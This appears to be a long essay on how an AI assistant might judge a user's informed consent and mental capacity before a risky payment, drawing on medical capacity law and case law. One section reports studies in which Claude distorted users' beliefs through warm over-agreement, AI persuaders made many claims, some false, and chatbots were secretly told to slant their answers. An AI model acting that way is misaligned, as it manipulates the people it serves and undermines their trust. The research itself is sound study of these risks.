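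Hypothetical consent, which Hanna also discusses, can lead to the opposite conclusion. It allows others to interfere with an ill-informed person if she would have agreed to the interference had she known the facts. This fits the case of Courtney, who would want someone to keep Stalin's skis out of her house, but it works badly when a person has asked not to know. If the figures for the venture would have changed the woman's mind, hypothetical consent would let the AI stop her and disregard her request not to hear them. When the AI can ask her directly, her answer is a much better guide than a guess about what she would have said.

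Cohen's review of *In Our Best Interest* gives another reason to respect her request. He replies to Hanna that someone can reasonably want a life in which she makes her own choices and bears the consequences, even though she doesn't want to fail. For her, the freedom to choose badly is part of a good life. She might feel the same about choosing without advice.

An AI could offer information without forcing it on anyone. It could say in a sentence what kind of fact it has ("I've found something about whether this company is genuine") and let the user decide whether to hear more, so that a user who declines knows what she is declining.

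### When the adviser also shapes the belief

The discussion so far has treated the AI only as a source of facts. But an assistant that talks to someone every day also influences her beliefs, including those about decisions it may later have to assess.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. To protect users' privacy, one AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose check on such a short scale.

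Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, compared with under 1% of those on software. These figures measure the risk of distortion. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, which they regard as a probable lower bound.

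In the conversations flagged for distorting users' beliefs, Claude more often agreed too warmly with what the user already suspected than invented things, which it rarely did. The user then built on that agreement. Most users who acted on distorted beliefs went on believing them, and users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. A user whose beliefs were distorted this way would probably feel well informed. If the same AI then checked whether she understood her situation, her answers would match what it had already told her.

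An AI can also change minds on purpose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on paid preparation. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6%.

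The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People hardly noticed whether the claims were true. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months, but by then someone may already have acted on the changed opinion, for example by moving her savings.

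Covert influence appears to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 American voters received a chatbot to use in everyday life. After a month, the researchers secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no vote. Another group used a normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

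The gap exists partly because the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw an argument about basic income, although the researchers had added features to encourage conversations about the economy. But people who probably had more occasions to see such arguments were no more persuaded, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

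This is reassuring about slow, hidden manipulation, but less so about a trigger that requires the AI to inform people first. A conversation about whether to send £80,000 tonight resembles the open conversation because it focuses on one decision. An assistant that manages someone's accounts also has reasons to discuss money all the time. But people may hold firmer views about their own savings than about basic income, and none of these experiments tested warnings before a large payment.

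The AI could therefore defeat the purpose of the trigger without overriding anyone. It could keep making claims, some of them false, until the woman gave up, and her change of mind would be recorded as voluntary. It could also spend weeks agreeing with her about a bad venture and then certify that she was well informed. *Situating Vulnerability* uses the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for vulnerability that a protective measure creates or worsens. An AI that both informs people and judges whether they are informed could easily produce it.

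As a precaution, the AI could ask for the woman's reasons before giving its own view, which would leave a record of what she believed beforehand. It could then state the missing fact briefly and name a source she can check without its help. Brevity wouldn't be enough, since the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues held to human limits still moved opinion by about ten points. Ideally, somebody else should judge whether she is informed, and preferably not a second copy of the same model, which might share the first one's errors. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent audits could detect a chatbot that starts giving slanted answers, and auditors could also check the AI's warnings for slant.

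### The deceived investor

Suppose in version B of the savings case the company doesn't exist and the money would go to the fraudster's own account. The woman is then wrong about what the payment is, much like the man who doesn't know what a vasectomy does. The company's nonexistence is almost certainly a deal-breaker for her. Because somebody lied to her, even Taylor would say her autonomy has suffered.

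The AI should still tell her before it blocks anything. It could say that the official register lists no such company and that the account belongs to a private individual, and show her where to check both facts. What it may do next depends on her answer:

- If she believes it and cancels, the AI has nothing to override.
- If she accepts that the company is fake and still wants to send the money, perhaps because she has fallen in love with the man behind it, she is no longer uninformed about the company. The AI would need another ground to stop her, such as a lie about the relationship.
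- If she says the fraudster warned her that the register is out of date, she is still mistaken about a fact she could check, and his lie is the reason. The trigger permits the AI to hold the payment.
- If she says she doesn't want to hear about the risks, she has probably accepted the risk that a real company will fail. She has not agreed to stay ignorant of whether there is a company at all, so the AI should tell her that much.

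The answer would be different if the company were real and the AI only thought its prospects were terrible. She might be badly wrong about those prospects, but once the AI has told her its forecast and reasons, she is informed enough to reject them. If the AI had praised the venture to her the week before, it should admit this and ask someone else to judge whether she now understands what she is buying.

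## Testing capacity as medical consent law does

The deceived investor in version B of the savings case is missing a fact, but the woman in version C may know every fact about the venture and still be unable to use what she knows because she is in a manic episode. Doctors have the same problem when a patient who is confused, sedated or mentally ill refuses treatment, and the law has a test for deciding whether they must respect the refusal.

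### Status, outcome and function

Law has defined incapacity in three ways. Under a status approach, a person lacks capacity because she belongs to a group, such as children or people diagnosed with schizophrenia. Under an outcome approach, she lacks it because of her choice, such as refusing an operation that nearly everybody would accept. Under a functional approach, she lacks it because of something she can't do, such as follow an explanation of the operation.

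Until the 1970s, American courts usually ruled a person competent or incompetent for all purposes. *Capacity, Informed Consent, and Third-Party Decision-Making* (Appel, 2024) explains that a person found incompetent often had a guardian with authority over every life choice and could regain control of those choices only through the courts. Doctors seldom needed a more specific test because they left patients so little to decide. In a 1961 survey, nearly 90% of American physicians said they often or always kept a cancer diagnosis from the patient. When patients began to make their own decisions, hospitals needed a way to tell which patients had the capacity to do so.

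Diagnosis is a poor guide to capacity. Appelbaum (2007) reports in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* that roughly half of patients in hospital with acute schizophrenia, and 20 to 25% of those admitted with depression, are impaired in at least one of the abilities needed for capacity. A rule based on diagnosis would also take the decision away from patients without these impairments. Appelbaum adds that no condition that leaves a patient conscious always removes capacity. The same patient may also manage a simple decision but not a complicated one, or be drowsy after a dose of medication and clear-headed before the next.

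The outcome approach was one of five tests that the psychiatrist Loren Roth and two colleagues found in American case law and clinical practice in 1977. Berg, Appelbaum and Grisso (1996), in *Constructing Competence*, reject it because "reasonable" tends to mean whatever most patients choose, and most patients accept treatment. Anyone who refused would start at a disadvantage. If an AI used an outcome test, the soft-paternalist trigger would also become much like a welfare floor. If risking all her savings were enough to show that the woman in version A lacked capacity, the AI could override her in all four versions.

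Some philosophers still defend a limited role for outcomes in judging capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Charles Culver and Bernard Gert's case of a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy. It has helped her before and nothing else has worked, but she is so frightened of it that she would rather die. Given her fear, her reasoning may be faultless. Culver and Gert would still call her incompetent, because most reasonable people would judge the refusal irrational. This standard is harder to apply to someone like a long-term dialysis patient who finds life unbearable and wants to stop treatment. Reasonable people disagree about how much suffering justifies that, and a majority's opinion seems a bad basis for deciding whether he can choose. One can instead ask the functional question of whether the frightened woman is able to consider the treatment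 at all.

Modern law mostly uses functional tests of capacity, which are tests of what a patient can understand and weigh. They allow for unusual choices and for people who can make some decisions but not others. They are also harder to apply than tests based on age, diagnosis or the choice itself, because somebody has to question the patient instead of just reading her notes or looking at what she chose.

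### The four abilities

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out the most widely used functional test in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). It assesses whether a patient can communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate their situation and its consequences, and reason about the options. Berg and colleagues later traced all four abilities to American statutes and judgments, although some courts require only two or three.

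Appelbaum illustrates the problem with a 75-year-old diabetic woman who has a gangrenous foot ulcer. Her surgeons recommend amputating below the knee, but she refuses because she feels she has lived long enough and would rather die than lose part of her leg. Her doctor of fifteen years has noticed that she is increasingly confused and thinks she may be depressed.

Communicating a choice is usually the easiest part. The woman has to make her decision known and keep to it long enough for others to act on it. A patient whose illness makes her change her mind every hour may fail this part.

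To test the patient's understanding, the doctor explains her condition, the operation, the alternatives and what will happen if she does nothing, then asks her to explain it back in her own words.

Appreciation is a patient's ability to recognise that the information applies to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another woman with gangrene who can repeat that her surgeons think she will die without an amputation, yet talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. She understands the surgeons but doesn't believe them. But disbelief doesn't always show a lack of appreciation. A Christian Scientist may reject a prognosis because she believes only prayer heals, and the assessor has to distinguish her religious conviction from a loss of contact with reality.

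Reasoning means comparing the options to reach a choice. The doctor might ask how the patient decided and why she thinks her option is better than the other. Her reasons needn't persuade him. Theorists leave the standard of reasoning rather vague, probably because most people would fail a demanding one.

If Appelbaum's patient can do all four things, her refusal stands despite the depression and mild confusion, though he would want her to do them fairly well because her life is at stake. Requiring better performance when the risk is higher is called the sliding scale.

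Clinicians and lawyers built this test mostly without a philosophical theory of autonomy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes whether competent decisions are also autonomous as an open question. The woman in version D, whose partner is threatening her, could have all four abilities, so an AI that tested only her capacity would send the money.

### The Mental Capacity Act 2005

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs most decisions about health and welfare for people aged 16 and over. It followed proposals in the Law Commission's *Mental Incapacity*. The Commission had developed them after a 1989 case showed that English law had no procedure for anyone, even a court, to make a medical decision for an adult without capacity.

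Three of the Act's opening principles protect the person before any test begins. Anyone judging an adult's capacity must presume that she has it until it is established that she lacks it. They may not conclude that she lacks it until "all practicable steps" to help her decide have failed. And they may not treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise.

The test itself has two parts, which the UK Supreme Court put in order in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021). The court asks first whether the person is unable to make the decision. She is unable if she can't do one of the following:

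- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain that information
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision by any means.

If she is unable to decide, the court then asks whether the cause is an impairment of her mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it works. The impairment can be temporary. Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide for residents, lists illness, disability, stroke, drugs and alcohol as possible causes. Feinberg's drunk man could therefore lack capacity on the night he agrees to a ruinous deal and regain it by the next morning.

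The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding at all. Remembering it for a short time is enough. A person passes the test of understanding if she could follow an explanation suited to her, such as one in simple language or with pictures. A patient who is baffled by a consultant's jargon may only need a clearer explanation.

Courts decide whether a person has capacity on the balance of probabilities. Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin (2023) point out in *Risk and Capacity* that although understanding and weighing both come in degrees, under the Act a person either has capacity or lacks it.

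### Where the two schemes differ

Someone can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The clearest difference is that the Act doesn't list appreciation. When the Law Commission proposed its test in 1995, Berg and colleagues complained that it merged several abilities into "understanding" and "using" information. They cited an American patient who refused treatment for schizophrenia because he didn't believe he was mentally ill and thought his brain had been "blackened". Such a man may understand what his doctors tell him and argue logically from his own premises. He plainly fails on appreciation, but an English judge has to decide whether his disbelief is a failure to understand the information or to use and weigh it. English judges do find people like him to lack capacity, so the practical difference may be small. A separate question about belief is probably clearer for a designer.

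The two schemes also treat communication differently. For Berg and colleagues, people who can communicate well but can't settle on a choice fail the communication requirement. According to the Explanatory Notes to the Act, the English test's communication category is a residual one, mainly for a few people with locked-in syndrome, and it excludes anyone who can blink an eye for "yes" or "no".

The largest difference is that the Act requires a link to an impairment, while Appelbaum and Grisso's four abilities concern only what the person can do, whatever the cause. Suppose a man is so infatuated with someone he met online that he can't take in any evidence against her. He may fail on appreciation and reasoning, but he has capacity under the Act unless infatuation counts as a disturbance of the mind.

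Like Feinberg's demand for an independent sign of impairment, the link gives some protection to the zealous, the lovestruck and the stubborn. But it also means that two people equally unable to weigh a decision can be judged differently because only one has a disorder. Critics regard this as an indirect return to the status approach.

### Inside a capacity interview

Neither scheme specifies what an assessor should ask. The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) assesses the four abilities in an interview of 15 to 20 minutes. *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging*, a review of tests for older adults, found that researchers used the MacCAT-T most often.

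Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues (2013) describe the procedure in *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*. The interviewer tells the patient about her disorder, the treatment options and their risks and benefits, then asks questions to see how much she has understood and whether she thinks the information applies to her. The interviewer then explores how she is reasoning about the decision, and finally asks her to choose.

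The questions on reasoning are the most probing. In *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer's Disease*, the interviewer checks whether the patient mentions any consequence of the options, compares the options, and can think of a consequence that nobody has told her about. For example, a patient might point out that weekly hospital visits would mean giving up her allotment, which shows that she is doing more than repeating what she heard.

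Each answer earns 2 points if adequate, 1 if partial and 0 if inadequate. The interviewer totals the points separately for each ability, up to a maximum of 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice.

The interview has no total score or pass mark. A total could mislead, because a patient who believes nothing her doctor says might get full marks for everything except appreciation and still be unable to decide. The assessor has to combine the separate scores with the clinical interview, the records and whatever else is known about the patient.

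*Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* (Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) shows why a low score can't settle whether a patient has capacity. The researchers gave the interview by telephone to 56 patients at two German university hospitals, all of whom had consented to treatment but not yet begun it. The patients averaged 3.33 out of 6 for understanding, 4.84 out of 8 for reasoning and 3.46 out of 4 for appreciation. Many didn't know whether their cancer was curable, and hardly any mentioned the option of treating only the symptoms.

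Sommerlatte and colleagues don't conclude that these patients lacked capacity. Some may have received a poor explanation or found it hard to take in. More than half of those who completed a questionnaire had clinically relevant anxiety or depression. The study found no significant association between these symptoms and the interview scores, though the sample was too small to rule one out. The result still suggests that a designer should test what a person can do rather than judge it from their fear.

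The MacCAT-T tests capacity to make treatment decisions, so an AI would have to adapt it for financial ones. This seems feasible, since the interviewer already tailors it to each patient's decision, and the review of tests for older adults mentions a similar interview about everyday problems.

### Three patients who said no

English courts had reached much the same test before Parliament passed the Act. In *Re C* (1994), C, a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia, was a patient at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, when his foot became gangrenous. A surgeon put his chance of survival without an amputation at about 15%. C refused, saying he would rather die with two feet than live with one. His delusions included an international career in medicine in which he had never lost a patient. More conservative treatment averted the immediate danger, but the hospital would not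 promise never to amputate, so C went to court.

Mr Justice Thorpe asked whether C could take in and retain the information about the treatment, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice. He found that C could. Schizophrenia had impaired C's general capacity, but he accepted that he might die and had made a clear decision. The judge barred the hospital from amputating without C's written consent. C would have lost under a status approach because of his diagnosis, and might well have lost under an outcome approach because of the risk of death.

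Ms B, the patient in *Re B* (2002), had no mental illness. A burst blood vessel in her neck had paralysed her from the neck down, and she wanted her doctors to switch off the ventilator she depended on. They had come to know her and could not bring themselves to do it. They proposed rehabilitation instead, or gradually weaning her off the ventilator, which she regarded as a slow and undignified death. A specialist in spinal injuries argued that she couldn't make an informed decision until she had experienced a rehabilitation unit.

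Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss rejected that argument. Patients often have to choose before they have experienced the alternatives, and if experience were a condition of capacity, Ms B would have had to accept the treatment to gain the right to refuse it. The judge also warned doctors not to confuse a patient's capacity with the nature of her decision, however grave. She held that Ms B had capacity and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. Ms B moved to another hospital, where doctors switched off the ventilator and she died. An AI that had seen thousands of ventures fail could easily repeat the specialist's mistake by insisting that the woman in version A can't know what losing everything would be like.

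The Court of Protection, which hears cases under the Act, came to the opposite result in *Barts Health NHS Trust v CG* (2026). Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Responding appropriately to the physical health needs* (2026) describes CG as a 59-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia and a large pituitary tumour who consistently refused surgery. He had a fixed belief that there was no tumour and that new glasses would cure his difficulties. Mrs Justice Theis found that he lacked capacity and authorised the operation, which might involve restraining him beforehand and afterwards.

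C and CG had the same diagnosis, and both refused standard treatment for a serious condition. C accepted what was wrong with his foot and preferred risking death to losing it. CG was choosing between surgery and glasses for a problem he didn't have, so the judge could learn very little from his refusal about whether he would rather keep a tumour than have an operation.

### The disability-rights objection

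Some disability-rights lawyers and campaigners think courts should not be sorting people this way at all. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. This is the authority to hold and exercise rights, for example by signing a contract or refusing an operation. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention distinguished legal capacity from mental capacity, meaning decision-making skills, which vary from person to person. The committee held that a lack of these skills never justifies taking away someone's legal capacity.

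The committee therefore rejected the status, outcome and functional approaches. It objected that states apply functional tests in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and that a functional test "presumes to be able to accurately assess the inner-workings of the human mind" before removing a basic right from anyone who fails. *Towards the Next Generation of Law* (2022) observes that the view of capacity law as inherently discriminatory has developed entirely since 1995, when the Law Commission finished the report that led to the Act.

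The committee wanted supported decision-making in place of capacity tests. The disabled person keeps the final say, and the state makes sure she can get help, such as a trusted friend to talk things through with, information in a form she can use, or a crisis plan she makes in advance. The committee also sharply criticised decisions made in a person's best interests, on which the Act relies, as 39 Essex Chambers noted in a *Mental Capacity Law Discussion Paper* (2014). If serious efforts fail to establish what someone wants, the committee would have others act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences.

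But support sometimes fails. Nobody can help an unconscious patient to decide, and when others act on their best interpretation of her wishes, they are the ones deciding. The committee can answer that they would at least be looking for her view rather than imposing their own. That difference is real, but somebody must still judge when support has failed, and this judgement looks a lot like a capacity test.

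CG's case is harder, because he was conscious and consistent. He preferred to avoid surgery, but following that preference would have defeated his broader aim, which was presumably to see properly. Mrs Justice Theis argued from equality that he should not be left untreated, since his lack of capacity should put him "in no worse position" than anybody else who needed the procedure. Mental Capacity Law and Policy welcomed this, citing many cases in which professionals "froze" when a patient with a mental health condition refused physical treatment, and the patient came to serious harm or died. The committee's supporters could reply that nobody restrains other patients who refuse surgery. Which comparison seems right depends on whether CG's "no" counts as a decision about his tumour, which a functional test is meant to determine.

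Another response is to keep the functional test but drop the impairment requirement, so that the law applies to everyone equally. In theory, this would address much of the complaint about discrimination, but assessors would probably still test disabled people more often than others. The infatuated man would also lose his protection from interference.

The Australian Law Reform Commission took a middle course. Under its principles, assessors still judge a disabled person's decision-making ability, but nobody may assume that she lacks it, and assessors must consider it in the context of the support available to her. The Act's duty to help people decide is similar, though it applies only because somebody may otherwise find that they lack capacity.

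Supporting someone's capacity to decide can also influence the decision. An assisted dying bill that was before Parliament in September 2026 would adopt the Act's test and its duty of support, so professionals would have to help terminally ill people gain the capacity to decide to end their lives. *Capacity, the 'support principle' and assisted dying* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) raises the worry that this help could become support for the decision itself, even inadvertently.

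The dispute remains open. General comments carry authority but don't bind states. Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 moved away from guardianship towards supported decision-making. The English bill, by contrast, would extend the capacity test to a new and very grave decision. Shipsides and colleagues expect capacity-based law to stay in place in many countries for the foreseeable future.

The objection is weaker against an AI that only declines to send a payment, because the AI removes none of the woman's legal authority and she can still ring her bank. But if the AI controls all her accounts and she has no other practical way to pay, the effect on her is much the same as that of a court order, though no court has been involved. The committee's positive proposal is useful in either case. A designer who doubts that an AI can test capacity well can still have it explain things clearly, offer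 to bring in a friend, and carry out a plan that the woman made while she was well.

### Testing the woman in a manic episode

In version C of the savings case, the woman tells the AI to put £80,000 into an honest venture tonight. In English law, the Act governs most health and welfare decisions, but Shipsides and colleagues note that the common law still governs the capacity to make a contract. A contract she makes without capacity generally binds her unless the other side knew, or should have known, about her condition. The venture's owners don't know, so she may be unable to recover the money later.

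An AI could still use the Act's test as a design. It would start by presuming that she has capacity. The size of the payment is a reason to pay attention but can't by itself rebut the presumption. Next it would help her decide by briefly setting out the relevant information, which is that this is all her savings, she may lose everything, she probably can't get it back, and she could also send less, wait or do nothing. If the offer will still be open next week, waiting until she has slept is also one of the practicable steps that could help her.

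The AI could then go through the test with her. It could assess some parts from her answers that evening, but it would need to have known her for longer to assess the others.

| Part of the test | What the AI could ask her | What it would need to know over time |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | What happens to your money if the venture fails? | How she usually likes to have finances explained |
| Retaining | The same question again, later in the conversation | Very little |
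| Using or weighing | What would you live on? What would make you wait, or send half? | How she has weighed large decisions when well |
| Communicating | Is this the amount you want to send? | Whether she has changed the instruction repeatedly this week |
| Impairment | How have you been sleeping? Have you felt like this before? | Earlier episodes, and recent changes in her sleep, spending and speech |
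| Causal link | Why this venture, and why tonight? | What she has said about such investments when well |

She may well pass the tests of understanding, retention and communication. People in a manic episode are often articulate, and she can probably say that the venture might fail and that £80,000 is all she has.

Using and weighing the information is the hard part. Suppose the AI asks what she would live on if she lost the money. She might reply, "My salary, and I'd have to work until I'm seventy, but I've wanted to do something like this for years." She has applied the risk to herself and thought of a consequence that the AI didn't mention. Even if she is in a manic episode, this answer points towards capacity, much as C's did.

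She might instead reply that the question doesn't arise, because she has worked out how markets move and can no longer lose. When the AI asks what would change her mind, she says nothing could. She can repeat that most ventures fail, but this doesn't affect her decision. Her case is closer to that of CG and his glasses. An AI needs to be careful here, because plenty of healthy founders and investors are wildly overconfident, and a person is entitled to reject a forecast. Her inability to treat losing as something that could happen to her counts against her having capacity, but one boastful message would not be enough to show that inability.

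Even if a person clearly failed to weigh the relevant information, the AI would still need to know why, and conversation alone is a poor way to find out. A person in a manic episode often doesn't recognise it, so she may sincerely say that she has never felt better. The AI might have seen her messaging at four in the morning all week and buying things she never normally buys, and it might know of an earlier episode with the same pattern. But it might also know that she has just changed to night shifts. A past diagnosis of bipolar disorder would help to explain these signs but would not be enough without them, since most people with the diagnosis are well much of the time.

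Appelbaum advises doctors to delay a finding of incapacity, where possible, until they have evaluated the patient twice, at different times, and he suggests consulting relatives and nurses who know the patient. An AI could talk to her again the next day and, with her prior consent, contact her sister. If it has met her only tonight, it has no record of what she is like when well. It could then find that she isn't weighing the loss but be unable to tell whether mania is the reason. In that case, the English test would leave the presumption of capacity in place.

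## Setting the threshold for riskier choices

If an AI can't tell whether the woman in version C is manic, the English presumption of capacity leaves her free to send the £80,000. Hardly anyone would mind if she were sending £80. But £80,000 is everything she has, and many people would want the AI to hold her to a higher standard of capacity, or at least to be surer that she meets the usual one. A sliding scale makes this reaction a rule by requiring more capacity, or more evidence of capacity, for riskier choices.

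### The case for a sliding scale

In 1982 an American presidential commission on medical ethics concluded that doctors could accept less capacity, and check for it less carefully, when a decision's consequences were minor. The bioethicist James Drane's slogan was "The greater the risk, the stricter the standard". Shipsides and colleagues describe two ways of applying this principle. Drane sorted decisions into three tiers, each with its own standard. Grisso and Appelbaum, who devised the four-part test of capacity, preferred a continuous scale on which the required ability rises with the ratio of risk to benefit.

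Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who had both worked on the commission's report, gave a widely cited defence of requiring more capacity for riskier choices. They argued that a capacity test has to balance respect for people's choices against protection of their well-being. The same person, with the same understanding, may risk almost nothing in one choice and her life in another, so it makes sense to tolerate more confusion in the safer choice. English judges took a similar view before the Mental Capacity Act. In *Re T* (1992), a case about a refused blood transfusion, Lord Donaldson said that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required".

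Feinberg applied the same idea to voluntariness as a whole, setting a higher cut-off for riskier and less reversible choices. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, therefore count him among the supporters of a sliding scale. But den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, groups him with Mill as holding that only a person's abilities determine whether her decision has authority. Berens and Kim's reading fits *Harm to Self* better, so a designer who adopts Feinberg's soft paternalism also adopts a sliding scale.

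### What clinicians do

Berens and Kim reviewed 41 publications that argue for or against a sliding scale. Twenty-two support raising the required ability as the risk rises, 12 support raising only the required evidence or confidence, and seven support neither. These figures describe scholars' positions and don't measure how assessors behave. But the most common argument in favour, made in 17 publications, is that a sliding scale fits medical practice, the law or the everyday idea of competence, and researchers can check part of that claim.

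In 2006 the psychiatrist Scott Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinicians to watch a videotaped capacity interview about joining a medication trial and 47 to watch one about joining a neurosurgery trial. The clinicians judged the two scenarios differently, and the difference depended on how risky they thought each trial was. Berens and Kim cite the study as evidence that clinicians use a sliding scale. Yet clinicians who watched the same scenario disagreed considerably with each other, and nothing the researchers knew about them explained why.

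*Difficult Capacity Cases*, a 2022 interview study of hospital psychiatrists in three jurisdictions, found that several of them knowingly set a higher threshold for capacity when a choice is riskier. In one case, an assessor had found that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The change of assessor may explain part of the reversal, but the case shows how new information about the risk of choking can change a finding about capacity.

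Teachers of research ethics still recommend setting a higher threshold for riskier choices. According to *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, a 2026 guide, the same person may have capacity to join a one-off interview study but not a randomised trial.

All this shows that clinicians are familiar with a sliding scale, but not that the scale is right. We also can't tell from Kim's experiment or the interviews what lay people would do.

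### Competent to accept but not to refuse

The best-known objection to a sliding scale starts from the odd result that a patient may have enough capacity to accept an operation but too little to refuse it. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, imagines Joe, a patient who needs a safe and simple operation to remove an early cancer. Agreeing is low-risk but refusing could kill him, so refusing requires more capacity.

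A patient who accepts treatment can also face the stricter test. A 2006 clinical guide on MDedge describes a 95-year-old man with heart failure, diabetes and liver disease. His doctors should examine his capacity rigorously if he agreed to a liver transplant, which would probably do him little good at great risk, but they could be more lenient if he refused.

The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected that choosing between two options requires a person to understand and weigh both. Joe can't sensibly accept the operation without understanding what would happen if he refused, so it is strange to say accepting takes much less ability. The woman in version C likewise must compare the venture with keeping her savings, whichever she chooses.

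Ian Wilks replied with the example of an acrobat of middling skill, who might be competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one. Rob Lawlor added a comedy sketch in which an inquisitor offers his prisoner "cake or death", and suggested that choosing death might require more competence than choosing cake. Neil Pickering, Giles Newton-Howes and Simon Walker suspect that the acrobat example confuses competence with safety, because removing the net makes the walk more dangerous without changing the acrobat's skill. Pugh explains that the analogy fails because part of being good at walking a tightrope is not falling off, whereas a person can decide autonomously and still choose something that harms her. If she couldn't, no competent patient could refuse life-saving treatment.

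Den Hartogh has a better solution. We find someone competent in order to give her authority over a choice, and that authority doesn't depend on which option she picks. If Joe isn't competent to refuse, his agreement has no authority either, and somebody else must consent for him. But the danger of one option can raise the standard of competence for the whole choice. Wicclair's argument therefore rules out separate standards for accepting and refusing, but not a higher standard for decisions about cancer than for decisions about lunch.

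An AI could easily adopt this version. The woman would need the same abilities to send £80,000 as to keep it, but the AI would test her only if she tried to send it, much as doctors usually question a patient's capacity only when he refuses their advice. Den Hartogh accepts that imbalance because testing everyone's capacity for every choice would be far more paternalistic.

Charles Culver and Bernard Gert object that a sliding scale confuses whether a patient is able to decide with whether her decision is rational. In *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (1990), they separate these questions more firmly than in their discussion of the patient who was terrified of electroconvulsive therapy. They argue that competence is neither necessary nor sufficient for settling when doctors may overrule a refusal. They would rather admit a few exceptions to the rule that a competent refusal stands than call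 a patient incompetent to preserve the rule.

According to den Hartogh, this differs from a sliding scale only in wording, since both views let doctors overrule the same patients for the same reasons. But he agrees that the scale conceals the paternalism. If risk helps determine who counts as competent, the rule "never overrule a competent person" becomes a tautology. For an AI, the wording matters more than den Hartogh allows. A company that promises never to block a competent customer's choice, but requires more competence for larger payments, has promised much less than she is likely to think.

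### More ability or stronger evidence

In 2022, Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker went further than Wicclair and called risk-related standards of competence a nonsense. *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements* (Douglas, 2022) sets out their reasoning. They see no logical connection between the risk of a choice and the ability needed to make it. A difficult choice might demand more ability, but the riskier choice is often not the more difficult one. People can struggle to choose between two harmless options and find a choice between life and death easy. The three repeated their claim in *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense* (2022), a reply to another critic.

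Douglas concedes that they may be right about what he calls the true standard of competence, the level of ability that makes a decision autonomous. Nobody chooses that standard, but assessors can't see directly whether a patient meets it. They are unsure how much ability she has and which theory of autonomy is correct. They therefore need a test, such as a score on the MacCAT-T interview, and they can choose how demanding to make it.

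A sliding scale for riskier choices can mean that they require more ability, or that they require stronger evidence of the same ability. Suppose a person can decide about money if she can understand a possible loss and weigh it. On the first reading, that might be enough for a payment of £80, but for £80,000 she would also have to compare several alternatives in detail. On the second, she needs the same ability for both payments, but the AI may assume she has it at £80 and has to look for signs of it at £80,000.

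Wilks doubted that the two readings differ in practice. He argued that a teacher who sets an easier exam lowers the standard for the grade and doesn't merely check it less carefully. Pugh answers that if a student passes an easy exam without having learnt the material, the result is wrong about him. The same distinction would matter if an AI overrode the woman's choice and it turned out that she had been able to weigh the loss all along. An AI that had been looking for evidence of that ability would have wronged her by mistake, while one that had demanded more ability could insist that it had been right.

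### A threshold in numbers

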